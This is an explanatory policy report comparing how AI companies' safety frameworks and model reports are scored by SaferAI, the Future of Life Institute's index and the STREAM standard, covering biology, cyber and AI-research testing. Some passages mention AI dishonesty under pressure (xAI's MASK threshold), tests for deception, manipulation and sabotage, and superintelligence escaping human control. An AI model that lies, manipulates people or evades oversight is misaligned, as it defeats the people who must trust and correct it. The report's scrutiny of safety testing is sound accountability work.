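Few companies put numbers in their thresholds, although they could do so without having a risk tolerance. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Most rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so the company has to decide after a test whether the result was meaningful.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the exceptions. A model becomes Critical if it produces an advance as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This is fairly concrete, although people could argue over what counts as an equally large advance. The threshold measures the speed of research, so OpenAI would need a further argument to connect it to thousands of deaths.

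Meta has moved in the same direction. Its April 2026 framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, uses scores on a set of simpler hacking challenges to decide whether a model needs harder tests. A model that falls short on the simpler set counts as "moderate or lower" risk. Meta gives no comparable figures for chemical and biological weapons and promises only a combination of automated tests, adversarial testing and studies with people.

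Numbers are rarer still for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give no company more than 10% for setting a numerical threshold on protections against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around the safeguards. xAI does set a limit of 1 answer in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, but the Future of Life Institute complains that xAI does not tie its figures to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards, which may help explain the low mark. A user who asked 50 restricted questions could get two or three answers without xAI breaching its limit, and xAI does not explain why that would keep the risk of a hundred deaths trivial.

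xAI's figure for loss of control is harder to defend. It accepts a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass.

Some companies score much higher than others for describing their safeguards in words. OpenAI gets 75% for its protections against misuse because it separates three goals: resisting attempts to get around the safeguards, detecting harmful use, and restricting some abilities to vetted users. But it gets only 10% for security, where it does not state how hard the model should be to steal. Meta gets 75% for security and 10% for misuse. Google DeepMind gets the highest score for a measurable security threshold, 50%, because it cites a scale from the research organization RAND that grades protection by the kind of thief it should stop.

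SaferAI also looked for an argument, like the calculation in the Larch example, that a company's capability and safeguard thresholds together keep residual risk within its tolerance. No company gives a full argument, and none could without a tolerance. Google DeepMind gets the highest mark, 50%, for explaining why more dangerous abilities call for stronger security. This reasoning is useful, but it does not show that the residual risk is acceptable.

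Ten of the twelve companies also say little or nothing about tracking dangers outside their own models, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. In Larch's risk model, either change could raise the risk above the limit even if Larch stayed the same.

Marginal-risk clauses loosen the thresholds further. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0. Meta's earlier framework was related, since its highest threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies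 released equally dangerous models, neither model would meet that threshold.

### Earlier rounds and other yardsticks

SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported that xAI came last. For that round, SaferAI graded companies out of 5, using every public document it could find, including model reports and research papers. SaferAI's own account, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, classed scores above 4 as "strong" risk management and found every company far from that level.

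The July 2025 round, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), introduced the 65 criteria and the percentage scale, and counted only the frameworks. SaferAI argued that a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits the company to a continuing practice. For example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in a 2022 paper, but readers cannot tell from it whether the company still does this. Counting only frameworks also stopped companies from gaining an advantage by publishing more.

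Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google. The two rounds counted different documents, so the lower scores do not show that either company had become less careful. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google did some good safety research but scored poorly because it made few solid commitments.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By June, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had replaced the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, so their scores in the table above are for the old versions. OpenAI and xAI were still using their 2025 versions.

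Assessments against other standards have produced very different scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, scored companies against 42 practices in the British government's 2023 paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The top company met 82% of them, more than twice the top score in SaferAI's assessment. The British list collected practices that were already emerging, whereas SaferAI's standard is based on what a mature industry would do, so the higher score does not mean that companies were doing better in 2023. The centre published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own marks and see how the totals changed.

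The type of evidence can also change how companies rank. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta commits more explicitly to modeling threats and monitoring its models after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. It also counts things like safety research, where Google DeepMind does much better.

Some later work covers fewer companies.

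*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is intended to assess how good a framework is as well as whether it is complete. It sets out seven criteria with 21 indicators, and each criterion is graded from A to F. Two criteria cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Three cover whether the company is likely to follow it, which depends on factors such as cost and whether the responsible staff have enough authority. The other two cover whether outsiders can see and check what is happening.

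GovAI suggests that graders could apply its rubric through surveys, audits or the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgments, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Graders using the rubric could penalize a company for setting a detailed threshold in the wrong place, which SaferAI's scoring mostly does not allow. But they would have to agree on where the right place is, which is much harder than agreeing on whether a threshold exists.

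### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scores companies' written policies, so a company with careful staff and a thin policy will look worse than it is, while one that ignores its own excellent policy will look better. The second problem has already occurred with xAI, which promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model report. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that a framework is supposed to let outsiders judge the company, so leaving out a subject is a real failing whatever the company does internally. That is a fair reason to use the scores to measure accountability, but they still do not measure safety.

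The marks also depend on judgment. The two reviewers checked marks that their colleagues had already given, so the process does not show how much independent scorers would have disagreed. Some marks are open to dispute under SaferAI's own rules. SaferAI is supposed to mark down words like "may", but xAI gets 50% on halting for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI gets the same mark for a plain commitment to halt development at its Critical threshold.

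Such disputes could change the order at the top, but they would not easily overturn the finding that the frameworks fall far short of SaferAI's standard. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add roughly 0.4 points to a company's overall score. Three changes of that size would erase Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, but raising a company from the median of 18% to 50% would take more than 80, which is more than one for every criterion.

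The ranking also depends on weighting the four groups equally. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead with an average of about 33%, ahead of Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth.

G42's position deserves extra caution because SaferAI developed the standard, helped write G42's framework and marked the results. The study discloses SaferAI's help with the framework. G42 receives 90% for both its risk committee and its annual external audits. The text of its framework may merit those marks, since help from people who know the standard would naturally produce a policy that fits it. The conflict of interest also affects the peer ceiling, because without G42 the best mark for a risk committee would fall from 90% to Meta's 25%.

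Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that already exist elsewhere, while methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. A lack of methods is a reasonable excuse for not calculating residual risk precisely, but not for leaving out a risk tolerance.

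The companies' strongest defense is that they need flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Companies are also still learning which precautions work, so a detailed commitment can turn out to be a mistake. Vague wording does less harm if a framework is mainly a working document for the company's own staff.

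Lawmakers increasingly treat companies' published safety frameworks as binding. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer firm ones, since "we may" is much harder to violate than "we will". Such a law could therefore lower companies' scores unless it also sets a minimum for what they must promise.

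## Grades from expert panels, and which dangers companies test for

Outsiders can learn from a company's safety framework which tests it has promised, but not whether it ran them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looks for evidence of both in its AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades for their testing, policies and wider conduct. In July 2025 the institute found that only three of the seven companies it graded (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A year later Meta reported such tests too, but four of the nine companies then in the index published none.

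### How the panel grades companies

The institute released its first index in late 2024, covering six companies, and has since published Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. Its staff collect the evidence, and outside experts grade it. For Summer 2026, staff gathered evidence up to June 3 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** how the company tests its current flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and who else tests it.
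- **Current harms:** scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of the published policy.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation.

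Each indicator has an evidence sheet with a definition, a rationale, the relevant laws and a column of facts about each company. Most of the facts come from model reports, research papers and news coverage. The institute also sends companies a survey (35 questions in 2026) about things they rarely disclose, such as the terms they set for outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered it. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

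Seven reviewers then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute provided a scale to keep the grades consistent. In the risk assessment domain, for example, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests and strong independent review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment.

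The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so a company's legal structure and whistleblowing rules count as much toward its overall grade as all its testing for dangerous capabilities.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
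|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
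| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a C, though its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute appears to round down, and a C+ starts at 2.3.

The overall grade is also a poor guide to how a company handles catastrophic risk. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above xAI even though xAI did better in risk assessment, largely because of the current harms category, where reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot had produced sexual abuse images. That is a serious failing, but it is weak evidence of whether xAI would notice that a model could help someone make a weapon.

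### Risk-assessment grades over three editions

The three leading companies' grades for risk assessment rose sharply in late 2025 and then fell back or stood still.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.50) | B (3.18) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.20) | B (3.00) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.80) | C+ (2.68) | C+ |

Google DeepMind's rise is the most puzzling, because the panel assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro both times. By the Winter 2025 edition, Google had published a fuller technical report on the model and had answered the institute's survey, which it had not done in the summer. Reviewers may have rewarded disclosure more than better testing. Anthropic's grade also rose, although the company had not repeated the trial with human participants that reviewers had praised in the summer.

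The institute had changed its grading scale in the meantime. Grades on the Summer 2025 scale reflected how confident reviewers were that a company would detect dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm. Grades on the later scale depend on the quality of the tests, the amount of outside review and how well the company controls serious harms. A reviewer could reasonably call a set of tests robust, which earns a B on the new scale, and still doubt that it would catch a dangerous capability in time.

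The scale stayed the same between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, so those two editions are easier to compare. But the companies had released new models, two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. Only four people served on all three panels. The institute does not disclose how many reviewers graded each domain, and replacing one reviewer in a small group can change the average substantially. If five reviewers graded risk assessment, replacing one who gave a B+ with one who gave a D+ would lower the average by 0.4.

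The Summer 2026 edition gives no numerical scores for individual domains. If a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, Anthropic's score fell by between 0.5 and 0.9 points, while Google DeepMind's may have barely changed. The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI as the new leader in this domain, citing its broader tests and its work with outside testers, but the published grades show a three-way tie.

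The grades are therefore better for telling groups of companies apart than for measuring progress. The same three companies led in risk assessment in all three editions, even though the scale and the panel changed.

### Who tested for what in 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared the latest model reports available in June 2025 and found that three of seven companies did substantive testing. Anthropic devoted 36 pages of its 122-page report on the Claude 4 models to catastrophic risks. OpenAI devoted 16 pages to them in its report on o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind devoted eight in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies gave results for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

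In about one page on Llama 4, Meta said that experts had tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it published no results and named no specific tests. The institute found no model report for xAI's Grok 3. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 had nothing on safety tests, and Zhipu AI's report on GLM-4 had one page on safety but nothing on these dangers.

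Some companies published results that an outsider could dispute, while others published none, so the gap between them is more than a difference in length. Length alone is a crude measure because a company can fill many pages with weak tests.

### Who tested for what in 2026

The table summarizes the institute's evidence sheets for Summer 2026. It leaves out tests for deception and manipulation, which some companies also ran.

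| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Adversarial testing by experts, long virology tasks, laboratory troubleshooting, evading DNA-order screening, designing biological sequences | Hacking puzzles, reproducing software flaws, attacking Firefox, an outside test on a simulated corporate network | Trend in overall capability, staff surveys, an executive's judgment |
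| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Laboratory troubleshooting, tacit knowledge, protein and DNA design, outside tests | Hacking puzzles, 15 simulated networks, a search for flaws in well-defended software, outside tests | Work on OpenAI's own code, machine-learning contests, debugging real experiments |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple-choice and open questions, attack scenarios written by experts, early results from a laboratory trial, outside tests | Challenges based on the skills and stages of real attacks, outside tests | Five research engineering tasks, outside tests for sabotage |
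| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge, laboratory debugging, multi-step computational biology | Hacking puzzles, complex realistic challenges, social engineering | Software engineering, machine-learning engineering, complete research projects |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Question sets on biology, laboratory protocols, cloning and chemistry | Two public tests | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | One public score, presented as a measure of ability | None |
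| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None |

Counting Meta, four of the nine companies (44%) now report substantive testing, compared with 43% in Summer 2025. The proportion hardly changed because the two companies added to the index since then, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, report nothing. Among the original seven, the number rose from three to four, and xAI went from no report to a short one.

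#### Biology

The three leaders use some of the same biology tests but reach different conclusions. All three test whether their models can troubleshoot virology experiments, using questions from the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having reached its High threshold but not its Critical one. Anthropic could not confidently say whether Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for known weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its early-warning level.

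Google reasoned that the model gives accurate and actionable information, but not in enough detail at critical stages to help an attacker significantly. Anthropic's experts found that Opus 4.7 was good at drawing together published research but overconfident and weak at anything new. These descriptions are fairly similar, so the companies may disagree more about where to put the threshold than about what their models can do. The evidence sheets are not enough to confirm this, because each company tested only its own model against its own rules.

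OpenAI gives the most detailed comparisons with people. One of its tests has three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. Twelve scientists with doctorates answered the same questions, and the 80th-percentile score among them was 36.4%.

#### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on older cyber tests. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, on a single attempt. Anthropic therefore also tested whether the model could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, using 50 types of crash with five attempts at each. OpenAI searched for new flaws in widely used, well-defended software. It rated GPT-5.5 below its Critical threshold because the model could not build a complete working attack on such targets without help.

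The companies also attach different consequences to the results. GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered Google's early warning but did not reach the corresponding capability threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no formal cyber threshold, so no score on these tests would have triggered safeguards under it.

#### Automated AI research

Companies differ most in how they test whether a model could speed up AI development. OpenAI uses problems from its own work, including 41 real bugs from research experiments and 20 bottlenecks that each held up senior staff for at least a day. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a public set of seven research engineering tasks, but omitted two that need internet access.

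Anthropic runs similar tasks but does not base its decision on them. It asks whether the pace of progress in its models' overall capability has doubled and stayed there, and whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The executive responsible for its policy makes the second judgment after talking to employees and watching how research is going. That judgment may address the real question more directly than any benchmark, but an outsider cannot repeat it.

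#### Meta, xAI and the companies with no tests

Meta's report on Muse Spark has more than 50 pages on catastrophic risks, up from about one for Llama 4. Meta concluded that the model was high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. Its tests included a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Meta acknowledged that some results understate the model's ability, because it ran the most sensitive tests on an isolated system without external tools.

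The panel raised Meta only from a D to a D+. On the institute's scale, a D means fragmented assessments with weak methods and no external review. That description does not fit the evidence sheet well, because Meta lists several outside testers, including SecureBio, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. One criticism in the published comments is that Meta omitted tests of manipulation, but the sheet lists no such tests for OpenAI either, and OpenAI received a C+. The reviewers may have had better reasons, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

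xAI's tests for Grok 4.1 take up about two pages. They show that the model performed much like Grok 4 in biology and well below human experts in cybersecurity. xAI does not assign the model a risk tier, so readers get the scores without learning what the company concluded from them. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes", including the lack of any data on automated AI research.

Z.ai said it released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety tests, but did not describe the tests. It also reported that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws in real software. Z.ai presented the score as an achievement, whereas Anthropic uses the test to assess risk.

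A company may run tests that it does not publish. The institute notes that no binding national rule in China requires companies to assess catastrophic risks from frontier models, and that Chinese companies rely less on voluntary disclosure. This helps explain why Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published no tests for these risks, but it does not explain why Mistral, a French company, has published none. Outsiders have no evidence for judging whether any of these four companies' models are dangerous.

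### Chemical weapons

Companies usually group chemical and biological weapons together, which can hide how little they test for chemical risks. The Future of Life Institute found in Winter 2025 that Anthropic had run no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, either internally or through outsiders. OpenAI applied its High threshold for biological and chemical risk to GPT-5, but every internal test the institute listed was about biology. British and American government testers did examine GPT-5's chemical capabilities.

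Google DeepMind and xAI used the chemistry section of a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Google also had experts assess open-ended answers, but only in biology, radiology and nuclear science. So for most of 2025, the best public evidence on whether a frontier model could help with a chemical weapon was a multiple-choice test or an unpublished government assessment.

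Coverage of chemical weapons improved somewhat in 2026. Anthropic had two chemistry experts and nine biologists try to get dangerous help from Opus 4.7, and its new thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons. Google extended its open-ended questions to chemistry, and Meta's report covers both chemical and biological agents. But Anthropic's other four tests in this category are all biological, and OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5 is still almost entirely biological. Companies may have good reasons for this, since an engineered virus, unlike a nerve agent, could spread far beyond where it is released. OpenAI says it puts biological threats first because they could be more severe. Even so, companies whose thresholds cover chemical weapons need some chemical evidence to support their assessments.

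### What the reviewers criticized

Reviewers have objected to how companies choose their tests in every edition. In Summer 2025, one wrote that companies usually fail to explain how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure. The reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest score had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time".

In Summer 2026, a reviewer criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The second criticism is stronger. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to see whether Gemini could manipulate people's beliefs, and set a threshold for the result. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run political influence campaigns, but set no threshold. OpenAI listed no tests for manipulation. A company could defend any of these choices, but outsiders can't assess its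 reasons unless it explains them.

Whether the complaint about narrowness is fair depends more on what the tests are for. The same reviewer thought the companies' focus was out of touch with harms already happening, including deaths. In Winter 2025, another noted that no company had assessed environmental harms, such as water pollution from data centers. Those harms deserve attention, but safety frameworks are deliberately limited to catastrophes, and the index has a separate domain for current harms. Marking companies down in both domains would count the same problem twice. The Winter 2025 panel also pointed out that companies give no probability that a future superintelligence would escape human control. That criticism is more relevant because the frameworks are supposed to cover loss of control.

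Reviewers also found very little independent checking. The institute did not find a company in any of its last three editions that had commissioned outside experts to verify its internal tests and its interpretation of them, though outsiders run their own tests on some models before release. OpenAI used at least five organizations for GPT-5.5, and two reviewers singled it out for the breadth of its risk coverage. But OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. Outside testing also leaves a company's own results unchecked, and companies often control what testers can publish. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment does not depend on their conclusions.

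In Winter 2025, reviewers praised Z.ai for being the only company that let outside testers publish without its approval. In 2026, Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing GLM-5, and its risk-assessment grade fell from a D+ to an F.

An Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditors will check whether a company has met its legal obligations, including those concerning its own framework. They would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but they might not flag a poor test if the company ran it as promised.

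### Reasons for caution

The index relies heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume official reports are truthful.

The index also omits some of the companies' models. The institute graded Anthropic on Opus 4.7, although Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. The July edition does not assess Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the companies announced in June.

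The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Its next index included an indicator for whether companies had endorsed the statement. Under another indicator, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey. Both are among the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would together make up about 3% of a company's overall grade. Neither affects the risk-assessment grade.

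The choice of reviewers could matter more, because several are prominent advocates of stricter controls on AI. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, called companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments on the Future of Life Institute's website. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and people who study catastrophic risk are more likely to worry about it. Still, a panel with different views might have graded the same evidence more generously. The findings about which tests each company published depend much less on the reviewers' opinions, and readers can check them against the model reports.

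Agreement between the index and SaferAI's scores is weaker confirmation than it seems. For the Summer 2025 edition, the institute used SaferAI's assessment as the evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, and the panel applied its own weights. Later editions kept SaferAI's four groups of criteria as the domain's indicators. In Summer 2026, SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence, but the panel did all the grading. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with xAI last among the five companies in the index that have frameworks.

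SaferAI and the panel disagree more about how good the frameworks are. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 35%. The panel, working from SaferAI's assessment, gave it a C, or 2.15 out of 4.3, which is 50%. For risk assessment, the institute's staff collected the evidence on testing from model reports and the company survey, so the two do not overlap there.

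## Whether model reports support their safety claims

A company can publish many pages of test results without showing that its model is safe. The AI Safety Index credits companies for running and reporting tests, but judging whether the results justify a release requires checking each claim in the report. Auditors who did this in 2025 found that even the most detailed reports left out basic facts about the tests and rarely explained why a model with high scores was still safe. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed several of these faults in reports published in September 2026, but both companies still give little justification for where they draw the line between acceptable and dangerous results.

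### What a reader needs to know about a test

Suppose Larch's developer reports only that the model scored 60% on a virology test and is therefore below the capability threshold. Specialists might average 90% on that test, or 20%. The questions might test recall of textbook facts or the ability to fix a failed experiment. Larch might also have refused a third of the questions. If those refusals were marked as wrong answers, it got 90% of the other questions right.

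McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that would settle such questions. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons, but not uplift trials or red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

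| Part of STREAM | What the company should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | To judge whether the test resembles any step in making a weapon |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the company wrote the grading criteria, who or what did the grading, and how far graders agreed | A short test gives a noisy score, and a lenient grader inflates it |
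| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing time | A low score may reflect refusals or a halfhearted attempt |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | To tell a real improvement from chance |
| Baseline | Human scores and who the people were, or another comparison and the reason for using it | A percentage means little without something to compare it with |
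| Interpretation | How the results lead to the conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and any disagreements | To check the reasoning as well as the numbers |

The margin of error can be large when a test has few questions. For a score of 60%, it is about 17 percentage points either way on 33 questions, compared with about 5 points on 322 questions.

The most demanding criterion is that the company should state its "falsification" conditions, meaning the results that would have led it to the opposite conclusion, and say whether it wrote them down before testing. Otherwise it can find a reason to discount any score it dislikes.

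Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not the quality of the test. An easy, irrelevant test can meet every criterion if the company describes it fully. A falsified test, like Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests, could also meet them.

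### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately and settled differences with the third. They also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

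STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so 23 count. Of these, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one of the three companies on at least one test, including eight that were fully met. Much like SaferAI's peer ceiling, these totals combine the best practice on each criterion, and no single report came close to meeting as many.

| Company and test | Criteria at least partly met |
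|---|---|
| Composite of the best practice | 16 of 23 |
| OpenAI, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

No company met the other seven criteria for any test. These include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating falsification conditions.

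Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The scores OpenAI reported had shown no progress between the two models, possibly because scores on the easier version had already reached their ceiling.

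Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but published none of them, so readers could not tell whether Opus 4 had to recall facts or plan a project.

Companies also report their methods poorly outside biology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to economic effects. Companies tended to disclose their test results but gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the answers scores too high, which would make it look more dangerous than it is on a weapons test and safer than it is on a test of good behavior.

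The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which was still the latest edition in October 2026 (Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, so the fall is not a clean measure of growing secrecy.

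### The missing step between scores and safety

A company can fully disclose a test and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch scorecard, examined this problem in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

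OpenAI's biological argument for o3 can be set out like this:

1. A model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.
2. On one of four tests, o3 did so well that the test was nearing saturation. On the other three it matched or beat human experts.
3. **Missing step:** a model with these scores still could not give novices meaningful help, for some stated reason.
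4. Therefore o3 is only "on the cusp" of the High threshold and has not reached it.

The missing step could be true, because novices might still fail at the hands-on parts of the work. But OpenAI did not make that argument or say what results would have changed its conclusion.

Anthropic's cyber argument for Opus 4 has a similar gap:

1. Hacking challenges involving computer networks are key indicators of catastrophic risk.
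2. Opus 4 solved two of four such challenges, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. It also did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.
3. **Missing step:** a model would have to do better than this, by some stated amount, to be dangerous.
4. Therefore Opus 4 does not have dangerous cyber abilities.

The second premise is incomplete here too, because Anthropic said only that Opus 4's performance on the simulated networks was "generally higher". Elsewhere Anthropic gave part of an argument, writing that a model would probably need to succeed consistently on a different set of challenges, which involve exploiting flaws in programs, before it could help much in real operations. That could have ruled out danger if Anthropic had based its conclusion on those challenges, but it named the network challenges as the key indicators.

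The other arguments varied in strength. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, but it never defined sufficient success, and its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. OpenAI also said its models could not solve realistic simulated networks without being given solver code, which might have been enough on its own if OpenAI had explained why. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, though it gave no threshold. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous, since Anthropic was already treating Opus 4 as possibly dangerous.

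### Elicitation and what companies disclose about it

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies were eliciting weaker performance from their models than a determined user would. He called his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic check, but some of the performance gaps are very large.

On part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in an earlier test by METR. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained the difference to readers.

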